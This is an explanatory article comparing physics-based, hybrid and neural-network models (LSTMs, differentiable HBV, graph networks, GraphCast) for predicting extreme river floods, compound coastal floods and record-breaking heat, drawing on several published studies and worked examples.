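Here x is the day's rain. The input gates add up to 1, so they divide the rain among the cells without creating or losing any. The table R moves stored water between cells under the same condition. Each output gate then releases a share of its cell's water, and the rest stays. Suppose two cells hold 40 and 10 mm, and 20 mm of rain divides into 15 and 5. With no movement between cells, they then hold 55 and 15 mm. If the gates release 10% of the first and 60% of the second, 5.5 + 9 = 14.5 mm leaves and 55.5 mm remains, which add up to the original 70 mm. One cell can collect water that never reaches the river, such as water that evaporates.

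A differentiable process model keeps the equations of an existing water model and uses a neural network to set their parameters. Hydrologists also call it a hybrid. A computer can calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the predicted flow, so training can pass the error back through the water equations to the network. Several hybrids use HBV, a Swedish model with separate stores for snow, soil moisture and groundwater. In the standard version of HBV, the share of rain that passes through the soil towards the river is

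(soil moisture ÷ soil capacity)^β

where β is a parameter. With a capacity of 200 mm and β = 2, a 60 mm storm sends on about 4 mm if the soil holds 50 mm and about 34 mm if it holds 150 mm, treating the soil moisture as fixed during the storm. The difference of 30 mm is an interaction between rain and wetness, and the equation contains it before training begins.

| Model | What its memory contains | What a hydrologist can inspect |
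|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Numbers without units | The predicted flow, and cell states whose meaning is unknown |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | Millimetres of water in unnamed cells | How much water each cell holds, receives and releases |
| Differentiable process model | Millimetres of water in named stores | Snow, soil moisture and groundwater, the flows between them, and parameters such as soil capacity |

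In one catchment, Hoedt's team found a group of unnamed cells whose total closely followed the snowpack calculated by an established snow model, although the network had received no snow data.

The stores' names also warrant some caution. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) point out that a hybrid is interpretable only by association. Its soil store has the name and equations of soil moisture, but HBV greatly simplifies real soil, and the network may set parameters that compensate for faults in the equations.

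### Training without the large floods

A flood's return period is the average number of years between floods at least that large, so a 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2022) used return periods to test a common belief among hydrologists that models built on physical understanding are more reliable in extremes than models learned from data.

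The study compared four models on 498 US catchments with largely natural flow. An LSTM and a mass-conserving LSTM were each trained on all the catchments together. The Sacramento model describes soil moisture with fixed equations, with parameters fitted separately to each catchment. The fourth was the National Water Model, a more detailed physical model that the US government uses for forecasting.

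In the main test, the researchers trained the first three models only on years whose largest flood had a return period of five years or less, then tested them on years with larger floods between 1996 and 2014. Across all catchments, that period had 185 annual peaks with return periods of 25 to 50 years, 91 of 50 to 100 years and 84 of more than 100 years. The training data therefore included none of these large floods, although the two networks could also learn from wetter catchments with higher flows.

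The 2022 paper reported that both networks predicted peak flows better than the two physical models in almost all conditions. It also reported that forcing the LSTM to conserve water lowered its skill in extreme events. The researchers had expected the rule to help with unusually heavy rain, because an ordinary LSTM can fail to account for the excess water.

*Corrigendum to "Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events"* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) corrects a mistake in the study's code, which had started each year on 10 January instead of 1 October and so divided the data incorrectly. In the corrected results, the LSTM, the mass-conserving LSTM and the Sacramento model all lost accuracy at a similar rate as floods became rarer. Both LSTMs still beat the Sacramento model on every measure at every return period. The National Water Model had the lowest error of the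 four for floods with return periods of 25 years or more, but its developers had calibrated it on the years 2009 to 2013, which are part of the test period and may include some of the large floods.

The mistake did not affect another test, in which the training years included floods of all sizes. In that test, every model's average error in peak flow grew with the return period, and the LSTM had the lowest error in every group. This test is now the better evidence that requiring a model to conserve water makes it somewhat less accurate in large floods. The corrected main test gives little reason to think that this loss of accuracy grows as floods become rarer.

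In an earlier comparison by Hoedt and colleagues, however, the mass-conserving network did slightly better than the ordinary LSTM. On the highest 2% of daily flows in 447 catchments, it underestimated flow by a median of 14.7%, compared with 15.7% for the LSTM. But flows this high occur on about seven days a year, so the result is only weak evidence about a 50-year flood. Frame and colleagues also found that this measure varied a lot between test periods.

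### Is biased rainfall data to blame?

Conserving water could lower accuracy because the rainfall data are wrong. If gauges record 80 mm when 100 mm fell, a model that conserves water has 20 mm too little. An ordinary LSTM can learn to correct such an error if the error is consistent. The hydrologist Keith Beven proposed in 2020 that this might explain why neural networks outperform physical models.

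*On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) tested the proposal with two rainfall datasets that have different long-term totals. One dataset, Daymet, probably overstates rainfall in the eastern United States. The table gives the median NSE over 530 catchments.

| Rainfall data | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento model |
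|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

With Daymet, the mass-conserving LSTM scored 0.01 below the ordinary LSTM, and the Sacramento model scored 0.12 below it. With NLDAS, the two LSTMs tied. Biased rainfall combined with a strict water balance can therefore explain only a small part of the Sacramento model's gap. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as the model's specific flow equations or being fitted to one catchment at a time.

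But these are average scores, and rainfall errors may matter more in individual floods. Acuña Espinoza and his co-authors examined four of the largest floods in the US data. In two of them, both in Oregon, more water flowed down the river than was recorded as rain. No model that conserves water could have reproduced those floods from the recorded rain alone. Melting snow may have supplied the missing water, but the snow part of the hybrid did not reproduce this meltwater.

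### Hybrids in the most extreme floods

Acuña Espinoza and his co-authors repeated the test with a hybrid model in 531 US catchments, again training only on years without a flood above the five-year level. The hybrid averaged 16 copies of HBV run side by side, with one LSTM setting all 210 parameters. The team compared the hybrid with an ordinary LSTM and with HBV alone, fitted separately in each catchment.

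Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV alone. Because the hybrid and HBV use nearly the same water equations, much of HBV's deficit must come from how its parameters were set, not from the equations.

The differences were smaller for flood peaks. The LSTM had slightly lower errors up to the 25-year level. Above that level, the hybrid and the LSTM were too close to say which was better. When the researchers retrained both from different random starting points, the hybrid had the lower median error in seven comparisons and the LSTM in three, with four ties. Neither model was accurate for floods of 50 years or rarer, where the typical error was close to 60% of the observed peak.

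The hybrid did have an advantage in the most extreme cases. All three models underestimated the highest flow in most of the 531 catchments, but the hybrid and HBV could produce higher peaks than the LSTM, and the hybrid's errors were slightly lower.

The results also varied by region. The LSTM did better in dry central parts of the country, where heavy rain can run straight off the surface. HBV sends all water through a store that releases it gradually, which flattens sudden peaks. In the Pacific Northwest, the hybrid did better for floods expected less than once in 100 years, many of which were larger than the LSTM could predict under any weather.

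### Why an LSTM's output levels off

The limit on an LSTM's predictions follows from its equations. The output gate is between 0 and 1 and tanh is between −1 and 1, so every h is also between −1 and 1. The final layer computes

flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_K·h_K

where b and the weights w are fixed after training. The flow can therefore never exceed

b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_K|

whatever the rain. In the test by Acuña Espinoza's team, this ceiling was 83.9 mm per day, and the highest flow the LSTM actually predicted was 78.9. Of the ten catchments with the largest errors in the Pacific Northwest group, seven had floods above the ceiling. Keeping large floods out of training made the problem worse, because the weights had only moderate flows to fit.

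Baste and her co-authors trained an LSTM and a hybrid model on 196 Swiss catchments without removing any floods. The highest flow in the training data was 183 mm per day, but the LSTM could predict at most 73. Only 66 daily values in the training data, about 0.01%, were above that limit. Squared error gives so few values little total weight, as in the case where both warning signs appear together.

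The researchers then replaced the rain on 201 very wet days in 25 catchments with design storms, the artificial storms engineers use to plan dams and drains. The sizes of these storms come from statistical estimates of the rainfall expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. In each catchment's highest-runoff event, moving from the 50-year to the 300-year storm raised one-day rainfall by 43% on average. The hybrid's predicted peak rose by 48% and the LSTM's by 25%. In the three events nearest the ceiling, rainfall rose by 39%, the hybrid's peak by 51% and the LSTM's by only 6%.

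The LSTM's highest output was 60 mm per day, well below its ceiling, even when the researchers fed in 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days. Less than a tenth of each day's rain therefore appeared as flow on that day. Saturated cell states explain only part of this. In one-day storms, many cells were still far from their limits, but the input gates kept most of the new rain out of the memory. Over three days of heavy rain, more cells approached saturation.

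More cells and more varied training data raised the limits but did not remove them. All flows below are in mm per day.

| Cells | Training catchments | Highest flow in training | LSTM's ceiling | LSTM's highest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Swiss | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| 256 | Swiss | 183 | 120 | 76 |
| 64 | Swiss and US | 299 | 115 | 84 |
| 256 | Swiss and US | 299 | 193 | 110 |

The hybrid has no such ceiling. Its network also saturates, but the network only sets the parameters of the water equations. In those equations, stores release water in proportion to what they hold, so the predicted flow keeps growing roughly in line with the rain.

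These storms were artificial, so there were no observed flows against which to check the hybrid's predictions. Hydrologists normally expect a larger share of rain to run off in larger storms, because more of the ground becomes saturated. The LSTM's predicted share fell, which is hard to justify physically, while the hybrid's stayed roughly constant, which may also be too low. On real weather, the LSTM did better, with a median NSE of 0.84 against the hybrid's 0.79 and lower errors on the highest 2% of flows. The hybrid's advantage therefore applies mainly to storms near or beyond the limits of the data.

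### A faster route for heavy rain

HBV lacks a fast route for water to reach the river, but the model is modular, so modellers can try to fix this without replacing the rest. In *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*, Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026) did this with a hybrid model that predicts hourly flow. They let wet ground release water faster and added a module for rain that falls faster than the soil can absorb it. A separate part moves the water down the river network.

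The hybrid was compared with published predictions from an hourly LSTM on 492 US catchments. Both models were trained on data from 1991 to 2003 and tested on data from 2009 to 2018, with no floods deliberately removed from training. The hybrid's median NSE was slightly lower, at 0.710 against 0.726. For floods of 100 years or rarer, however, its typical error in peak size was about 39%, against 59.4% for the LSTM, a relative reduction of 34%. Its typical error in the timing of the peak was 3 hours, against 5.5 for the LSTM.

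The two models used different weather data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the water equations. The hybrid used a rainfall and temperature dataset called AORC, while the LSTM used NLDAS. Better rainfall data in heavy storms would reduce peak errors in any model. The hybrid also divided each catchment into about 55 small areas on average, whereas the LSTM used one average for the whole catchment, which can hide a storm over a few steep valleys. The comparison also used test floods chosen by their observed size, which favours any model that tends to predict high. This is a general difficulty in scoring predictions of extremes.

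Yang's team also tested an LSTM that used AORC, but its median NSE on the same catchments was only 0.457. Such a weak model is poor evidence of how the better LSTM would perform with the same weather data.

Comparisons between versions of the hybrid avoid these problems, because every version used the same weather and the same small areas. Adding the fast-runoff changes raised the median NSE only from 0.706 to 0.710, but it lowered the error in peak size at every return period, most of all for sharp floods in small, dry catchments. In several individual floods, the version without these changes produced far too little water. The extra module makes the model more complicated but no harder to check, since its purpose is stated and a hydrologist can see when it produces water.

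In the same kind of test, giving the hourly model almost a year of earlier daily weather, instead of about two months of hourly weather, raised the median NSE from 0.643 to 0.710, because snow and groundwater can build up over many months. How the model moved water down the river made little difference in these catchments, but across a larger set of US gauges it mattered for rivers draining more than 10,000 square kilometres. There, replacing a fixed delay pattern with equations in which high water moves faster cut the typical peak error from 40% to 32.5%.

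The case against physical equations on grounds of average accuracy is also weakening. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) reports a process-based model that matches deep-learning accuracy on three continents.

### Storms up to ten times the largest

When a model's prediction of a real flood is wrong, the error can come from the model, the rainfall data or the river measurements. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the last two sources by testing models on an invented catchment with generated weather. Each of its 37 tests checks whether a model obeys one physical rule. Many of them run the model twice, with a single change in the weather, and compare the results.

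One test multiplies the largest storm in the generated record by up to ten, and a model passes if at least 10% of the added rain reaches the river. In a publicly released LSTM from the family behind a global flood-forecasting system, 35 of the 526 mm of added rain reached the river, or 7%, although the catchment's soil could hold only 320 mm in total. In a simple model that conserves water exactly, the share was between 56% and 100%. A differentiable version of HBV also passed, but it failed six other tests. The table compares the HBV version's results with the LSTM's on four tests.

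| Change in the weather | Required result | LSTM | Differentiable HBV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest storm made up to ten times larger | At least 10% of added rain runs off | 7% | Passed |
| Same weather given hourly instead of daily | Runoff differs by at most 10% of the rain | 73.8% | 12.1% |
| Snow falls as rain instead | Runoff differs by at most 5% of the rain | 8.4% | 34.8% |
| One storm added | Later runoff never falls below the original run | Fell by 0.18 mm per day | Fell by 0.28 mm per day |

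Physical equations thus helped with extreme rain but did not guarantee sensible behaviour elsewhere. One likely reason, seen in the hourly test, is that the parameters of this HBV version came from daily data and so probably suit only daily steps.

Another test checks whether a model captures the interaction between heavy rain and wet ground, which causes many floods. It applies the same 60 mm storm to a dry catchment and a wet one, and requires the wet one to produce at least 1.2 mm more runoff. The LSTM produced 16.4 mm more and passed. Li and his co-authors also tested five versions of a different water-conserving network, saved at different points in its training. All five kept the water balance almost perfectly, but four failed the wet-ground test. Three of them produced only 0.1 to 0.4 mm more runoff from the wet catchment, and one produced 2.3 mm less.

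The LSTM had learned from real catchments, but these tests used an invented one, and the researchers had to fill in some of the LSTM's inputs with averages or estimates. It may have failed some tests because the invented catchment was unlike anything in its training data. The exact figure of 7% is therefore a poor guide to the LSTM's errors in real rivers. The result is still a concern, because an extreme storm is also unlike the training data.

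### Which restrictions hurt and which helped

The water balance alone does not explain why the hybrids did better in extreme storms. Conserving water sets the total amount of water but not how fast it reaches the river, and that timing determines the peak. It also carries errors in the recorded rain into the predicted flow. In the LSTM tests, enforcing the balance reduced accuracy slightly or not at all on average, and probably reduced it somewhat in large floods.

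The clearest harm came from leaving out a fast route for rainwater. When all the rain had to pass through slow stores, the model underestimated the peaks of the sudden floods that occur in dry or steep catchments. Adding a fast route reduced this error with little effect on the average score. This matches the expectation that a modular model fails in rare conditions when it lacks a link between two causes. The error came from the choice of parts rather than from modularity itself, since the repaired model was still modular.

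Hybrids gained most from equations in which flow keeps rising with rain. These equations matter little in ordinary weather, where an LSTM has many examples to learn from and usually predicts better. In a storm larger than any in the record, the LSTM's gates and its ceiling limit how high its prediction can go, while the hybrid's predicted flow keeps rising with rain, which is at least physically plausible.

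Hydrologists could have found several of these faults before a flood. They could have seen from HBV's equations that the route was missing. In the hybrid that Acuña Espinoza's team tested, the network set the parameter β to the edge of its permitted range during intense storms, a sign that the equations did not allow the required response. The LSTM is opaque, but anyone with its final weights can quickly calculate its ceiling and compare it with the largest flood on record.

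Other faults are harder to find without access to the model's stores. Li's team fitted two simple models to the same river record, and one model had a hidden leak that lost 15% of its water. Their NSE scores were 0.97 and 0.93, both very good by the usual standards. Adding up the water in the leaking model's reported stores and flows reveals the loss immediately, but an inspector can't do this check on an LSTM that reports only river flow.

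## Coastal floods: rain and high sea level together

In the river models, water that reached the channel could always flow away. Near the coast, a high sea can block that flow. Most coastal drains and canals empty by gravity, so outflow depends on how far the water in them stands above the sea. When the sea rises to the same level, outflow stops and rainwater stays on land.

Suppose a district's drains can remove 40 mm of rain in six hours when the sea is low and none when it is high. A 30 mm storm at low sea leaves no water behind, and neither does a high sea without rain. The same storm at high sea leaves 30 mm. The second difference is 30 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 30 mm, so the entire flood comes from the interaction between rain and sea level.

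Real coasts are more complicated, because engineers manage the water and the ground stores some of it. *Deep Learning Models for Flood Predictions in South Florida* (2023) describes the last stretch of the Miami River, where the tide strongly influences the water level and pumps can discharge extra water during high tides and storm surges (the rise in sea level that a storm adds to the tide). *Multi-Source Dynamic Graph Learning for Compound-Flood Forecasting in Managed Coastal Systems* (2026) points out that the groundwater level before a storm also matters, because it affects how much water the ground can still absorb.

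In *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether forecasting models learn the joint effects of rain and high sea level. They compared four designs, from an opaque network to a pure water-balance model, on real canals and rivers and on simulated drainage systems.

### Four designs

Every design takes in recent water levels and specified future values for rain, tide, surge, and gate and pump settings over the forecast period. A user can therefore change one of these future values and see how the forecast changes.

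The graph network is the opaque design, and nothing in its structure is specific to water. It treats each water gauge, rain gauge, gate and pump as a point in a network and updates each point three times using the average of its neighbours.

The mixed design adds a physical part to a larger neural network. The physical part calculates flows between points but holds all water levels at their last measured values, so water that backs up in one place cannot slow the calculated flow in another.

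The other two designs are modular models that calculate the level at each point step by step:

new level = old level + (inflow − outflow + rain) ÷ storage area

The flow along each link grows with the difference in water level between its ends. At the coast, the model sets the level to the tide plus the surge. When the sea is higher, less water flows out through the last link, so the water behind it rises, and one step later the flow through the next link upstream slows too. The pure water-balance design uses only these equations, while the corrected design adds a small neural network that can shift each level by up to 1 cm an hour.

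For the Miami-Dade canals, the graph network has about 119,000 adjustable numbers, the mixed design about 638,000, the corrected water-balance design 7,891, and the pure water-balance design 2,130. An inspector can read the predicted flow along every link of the two water-balance designs, but their equations do not guarantee that rain and sea level will interact. If flow were exactly proportional to the difference in water level and the storage areas were fixed, the effects of rain and sea on each water level would add up. Any interaction therefore has to come from learned flow laws that are nonlinear or learned storage areas that vary with water level.

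### Forecasts on real canals and rivers

Zheng and colleagues scored 48-hour forecasts over whole years. The models' inputs were the tide, a rough statistical forecast of the rain, and the latest surge, gate and pump values, held constant. The table gives the median NSE across gauges. The bottom row is a baseline that repeats the last measured level.

| Design | Miami-Dade 2019 | Miami-Dade 2022 | Northern England 2019 |
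|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.811 | 0.787 | 0.623 |
| Mixed | 0.804 | 0.718 | 0.613 |
| Corrected water balance | 0.774 | 0.612 | 0.626 |
| Pure water balance | 0.752 | 0.653 | 0.546 |
| Repeating the last level | 0.755 | 0.704 | 0.523 |

In 2022, when Hurricanes Ian and Nicole struck Florida, the graph network lost little accuracy, while both water-balance designs became less accurate than the simple baseline. This is only suggestive evidence of a checkable model failing in rare conditions.

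The scores cover every hour of the year, so they do not show how the models did during the hurricanes. The researchers also retrained every model for 2022, using 19 months of data instead of three years. The three training runs of the corrected design gave very different results, with a standard deviation of 0.095, and two of them had stopped early. The highest surges of 2022 were below the training maximum at two tide gauges and exceeded it by less than a centimetre at the third.

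Poor inputs explain part of the difference. When the researchers supplied the actual rain, surge and gate settings for 2022, the pure water-balance design scored 0.755 and the graph network 0.817. The gap between them shrank by more than half.

In England, the corrected design and the graph network were nearly tied. But the English data include no tide gauge, so they can't be used to test how either one handles high sea levels.

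A separate score for high water in Miami-Dade in 2019 gives slightly more direct evidence. It is the number of correct warnings divided by the total number of correct warnings, missed events and false alarms. High water means the top 5% of levels in the training data. The graph network scored 0.73, the corrected design 0.70 and the pure design 0.67, while repeating the last level scored 0.68. The order is the same as for the average score, but water was this high in about 6% of the measured hours, so the score covers far more than extreme floods.

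### Paired simulator runs

None of these scores shows whether a model responds correctly to more rain or a higher sea level. Each real flood happens once, so nobody can observe how it would have unfolded with a lower tide. Zheng and colleagues therefore used SWMM, a stormwater simulator from the US Environmental Protection Agency, to simulate the same storm repeatedly with different futures.

Their main test network drains about 1.3 square kilometres to a single outlet. A one-way flap gate at the outlet lets water out but keeps the sea from flowing in. The researchers trained the four designs on 600 simulated storms and tested them on 150 others. Each test went as follows:

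1. They ran the storm in the simulator until two hours before the heaviest rain.
2. They continued it for six hours with its original rain and sea level, and recorded the peak water level at each of 207 points.
3. They repeated the run with an identical history but added 25 mm of rain, raised the sea by 30 cm, or did both.
4. They made the same changes to the inputs of each trained model and compared the change in its predicted peaks with the change in the simulated ones.

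They summarised each response as the median ratio of the model's change to the simulator's across all points and storms, leaving out changes too small to measure. A ratio of 100% means the model's typical response was the same size as the simulator's.

| Design | NSE with actual rain and sea level | Median response to added rain | Predicted peak fell when it should have risen | Median response to a higher sea |
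|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.934 | 71% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Mixed | 0.944 | 92% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Corrected water balance | 0.807 | 97% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Pure water balance | 0.674 | 86% | 0.3% | 0% |

### Added rain

The three designs with water equations recovered 86% to 97% of the typical effect of added rain. The graph network recovered 71%, and in about one case in five it predicted a lower peak when the simulated peak rose. Its average score was only 0.01 below that of the mixed design, which made this mistake a tenth as often. The pure water-balance design had the worst average score of the four but almost never got the direction of the change wrong, partly because rain can only add water in its equations.

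The water-balance designs did less well in other tests of the response to rain. The researchers also estimated how much the rest of each storm's rain contributed to the peak, a much larger change in rainfall than an extra 25 mm. The simulated contribution averaged 48.5 cm. On average, the graph network underestimated it by 3.0 cm, the corrected water-balance design by 13.6 cm and the pure one by 14.5 cm. The graph network also ranked the points by the effect of rain more accurately than either water-balance design.

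The designs ranked in the opposite order for added rain on another simulated system, which was based on the published layout of the Marina Barrage in Singapore, where gates and pumps release water from a reservoir into the sea. The graph network recovered 106% of the effect of added rain and the mixed design 98%, while the corrected and pure designs recovered 43% and 26%. A model with a readable water balance can therefore still get the size of the response wrong.

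When the researchers held the barrage's pumps at fixed settings, both water-balance designs predicted that the reservoir level would change in the same direction as in the simulator, while the graph network and the mixed design predicted the opposite. In the training data, more pumps ran when the water was high, so a model that learns from correlations can treat pumping as a sign of high water. The mixed design started with the right direction built in but lost it during training.

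### A higher sea

In the simulator, raising the sea by 30 cm increased the average peak by more than 1 cm at 86 of the 207 points. It did so at no more than four points in any graph network or mixed-design run, and at only one point in each of the water-balance designs. All of these points were next to the outlet.

The cause differed between designs. In the graph network, information travels one link per update, so with three updates a change at the outlet can reach only four of the scored points. In the mixed design, it can reach six. The median response near the outlet must therefore be zero for both designs. At the points the change could reach, the graph network recovered 43% of the effect and the mixed design recovered 8%.

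The water-balance designs update their levels 24 times in six hours, so a change in sea level can travel inland and reach 93 points, including 19 of the 23 points that it affects most consistently. But training did not produce this effect, and the designs' median response was zero.

One likely reason is that learning the effect would hardly have improved the average score. In the training data, the surge typically changed by only 0.03 cm over six hours and changed by more than 10 cm in just 7% of cases. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in water level near the outlet each cause explained after accounting for the others. Rain explained 64%, the tide 4% and the surge less than 0.01%. The larger sea rises in the test created combinations that were rare in the training data but within the region it covered. With 30 cm added, the rise was above the 99th percentile of training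 in 91% of storms but never above the maximum.

The researchers tried three remedies. They trained the graph network and the mixed design on more storms with surges, or added pairs of storms that differed only in the surge. They made the outlet link one-way in the water-balance designs, because the original equations had left out the flap gate. An inspector could have noticed that omission, much as hydrologists could see that HBV lacked a fast route for rainwater. But fixing it did not help, and the small response next to the outlet became even smaller.

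No remedy raised the median response above zero. But the paired storms brought the graph network's response close to the simulated one at three of the four points it could reach, which suggests that the training data were part of the problem. The researchers did not try paired storms on the water-balance designs, which have enough reach to benefit at more points. Most training runs of those two designs also stopped early on this network. Better training might therefore produce the missing response, so the experiment does not show that water-balance equations cannot produce it.

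### Rain and sea together

The simulator's results also show the interaction directly. Near the outlet, the added rain raised the peak by 8.4 cm on average, the higher sea raised it by 8.1 cm, and both together raised it by 18.6 cm. The average interaction was therefore about 2 cm, the amount by which the joint rise exceeded the sum of the separate rises. There were larger effects in both directions, and in some places the joint rise was smaller than the sum. Across the whole network, the interaction was large enough to detect in 24% of cases, where a case is one point in one storm.

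All four designs recovered fewer than 1% of the detectable interactions. An interaction counted as recovered only if the model produced one in the right direction that was large enough to detect. Where the interaction was detectable, each model's average error was 6.5 cm, the same as for a model that assumes no interaction.

This failure largely follows from the previous one. If the predicted peak does not depend on sea level, the second difference for rain and sea level is zero, however the peak responds to rain. The results therefore do not show whether any of these designs would combine the two causes correctly once it had learned the effect of each.

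On average, the larger error was missing the sea's own effect. Adding the two correct separate effects would give a rise of 16.5 cm, fairly close to the true average of 18.6 cm. An additive model with an accurate curve for the sea would therefore have come closer on average than any of the four models, though it would still have been wrong in many places.

The missing response to sea level matters most for warnings. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,735 cases near the outlet in which the water started below the high-water mark. With 25 mm more rain and a sea 30 cm higher, the water rose above the mark in 74% of cases in the simulator, but in only 26% in the graph network's forecasts. For the mixed design, the share was at most 32%, even with the largest combined increases. Zheng and colleagues did not report these figures for the water-balance designs.

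### Why wrong models pass the check on real data

To check how a model responds to rain in a real watershed, an analyst can compare two forecasts of the same flood, one made with the predicted rain and one with the rain that fell. The analyst does this for many floods and fits a line relating the difference between the two forecasts to the difference between the observed peak and the first forecast. If the slope is near 1, the model appears to respond correctly to rain.

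The weakness is that the first forecast appears in both differences. In this invented example, the model has only half the correct response to rain, and levels are in centimetres:

| | Heavy storm | Light storm |
|---|---|---|
| Observed peak | 120 | 90 |
| Peak if only the forecast rain had fallen (unknown in practice) | 80 | 80 |
| Model's peak with the actual rain | 120 | 90 |
| Model's peak with the forecast rain | 100 | 85 |

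The unexpected rain raised the two peaks by 40 and 10 cm, but the model predicts rises of only 20 and 5 cm. The observed peaks are also 20 and 5 cm above the model's first forecasts, so the slope is exactly 1. The model passes even though it predicts only half of each rise, because its first forecasts are too high by the other half. This could happen if the rising water had already led the model to include some of the coming rain in those forecasts.

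More generally, the slope is

1 + Cov(P, E) ÷ Var(P)

where P is the change the model predicts, E is its error when given the actual rain, Cov is covariance and Var is variance. A slope of 1 means only that the error is unrelated to the predicted change.

The researchers tested whether the check would catch errors by altering the models' inputs on the simulated network. All the versions that received only half of each change in rain and sea level passed the looser form of the check for rain. A version of the mixed design that received every change in reverse also passed.

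A stricter form of the check rejected all the altered versions, but it also rejected both water-balance designs for rain and accepted the graph network, which predicted the wrong direction in a fifth of the paired runs. It required a trained model to predict the right direction at least ten percentage points more often than an untrained copy with random settings. Untrained water-balance models already got the direction right in 99% of the cases where they predicted a measurable change, so no trained version could pass.

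### What "not checkable" means

Zheng and colleagues use a method they call evidence grading to classify each kind of explanation, for each design and water system, as supported, partly supported, shown wrong, not checkable or not tested. For every design on the simulated coastal network, the response to added rain was partly supported and the response to a higher sea was shown wrong.

In all six real regions, every explanation of how rain, surge or another cause affects the water was judged "not checkable" because the available evidence was insufficient, whatever the form of the model. An analyst can read every equation of the pure water-balance design and confirm how it reached a forecast, but can't confirm that the real water would have responded as the equations predict, because no record exists of the same flood with a different tide.

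Readable equations can make an untested explanation look more convincing than it should. At the Miami-Dade gauges with a direct link to the tide, the trained models with water equations attributed substantial parts of some peaks to the surge. Untrained copies of these models gave surge contributions of similar size, so much of what the trained models appeared to have learned came from how the researchers had connected the gauges to the sea.

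The simulated results show that a model whose water balance is open to inspection can still fail to capture the joint effect of rain and sea level. The opaque network also failed to capture it, so the results give no reason to prefer an opaque model for this task. The researchers did not fit the test network to the Miami-Dade canals, so the results do not measure the error in Miami.

An engineer could have found the missing response in any of the four designs without a simulator, by raising the sea level in the inputs and seeing that the forecast barely changed beyond the outlet. The engineer could also have counted the graph network's updates to see how far inland the sea's influence could reach. But neither test can show how large the response should be on a real canal.

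## Record heat: physical equations against learned forecasts

The flood models in the last two sections took the weather as an input. Forecasting the weather itself allows a larger test, because forecasters now run physical models alongside opaque neural networks, and a single year of forecasts can cover more than 100,000 local heat records.

### A physical model that nobody can follow by eye

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how the air in each cell changes over short time steps. Its equations express physical laws, such as the conservation of mass and energy. A leading example is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

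The IFS is partly checkable because it is modular. An expert can read the equations for each process and inspect the temperature, wind and moisture they produce at every step. But its high-resolution version, HRES, has cells about 9 km wide, which makes roughly six million columns of air, too many for anyone to trace a whole forecast through. Some parts are also approximations, because processes such as cloud formation happen on scales smaller than a cell.

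A learned weather model is a neural network that predicts the next state of the atmosphere from patterns in past weather. In the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), the statistician Sebastian Engelke argues that such networks struggle beyond the range of their training data, while physical laws keep a model reliable even in atmospheric states that nobody has observed.

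### Records in 2018 and 2020

Engelke helped test this argument in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026). The team compared HRES with three learned models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. They also tested operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

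The records came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. For each land cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, the heat record was the highest temperature between 1979 and 2017. Any higher value at midnight or noon UTC in a test year counted as a new record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. About one in 1,100 of the temperatures tested was a heat record. Many of these came from the same heatwaves, and because each month had its own record, a mild day could count if it was unusually warm for January.

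Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts). All three networks predicted wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest error at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

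The networks predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones, and they underestimated record winds. They also forecast too few records. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin, and HRES underestimated large heat and wind records only mildly.

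Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in their training data. They inferred this cap from the pattern of errors, whereas the ceiling on the learned river models' predictions in extreme floods follows from the models' equations.

Unfamiliar weather is unlikely to be the whole cause. The operational GraphCast was tuned on data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year, yet it still did worse than HRES on the records set in 2020.

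### Why a mean forecast is milder than a record

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* that the comparison had mixed two kinds of forecast. HRES calculates one way the weather could develop. GraphCast and similar networks learn by minimising squared error, and the forecast that minimises expected squared error is the mean of all possible outcomes.

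Suppose the local record is 40 °C. There is a 20% chance that hot air arrives and raises the temperature to 43 °C, and an 80% chance that it stays at 36 °C. The mean is 0.2 × 43 + 0.8 × 36 = 37.4 °C. A network that has learned these probabilities perfectly will forecast 37.4 °C, which is below the record, despite the 20% chance of a new one. The table compares this forecast with two others over many such days.

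| Forecast | Average error on record days | Average error on other days | Mean squared error, all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean, 37.4 °C | −5.6 °C | +1.4 °C | 7.84 |
| Always 43 °C | 0 °C | +7 °C | 39.2 |
| One of the two outcomes, drawn at random with the right chances | −5.6 °C | +1.4 °C | 15.68 |

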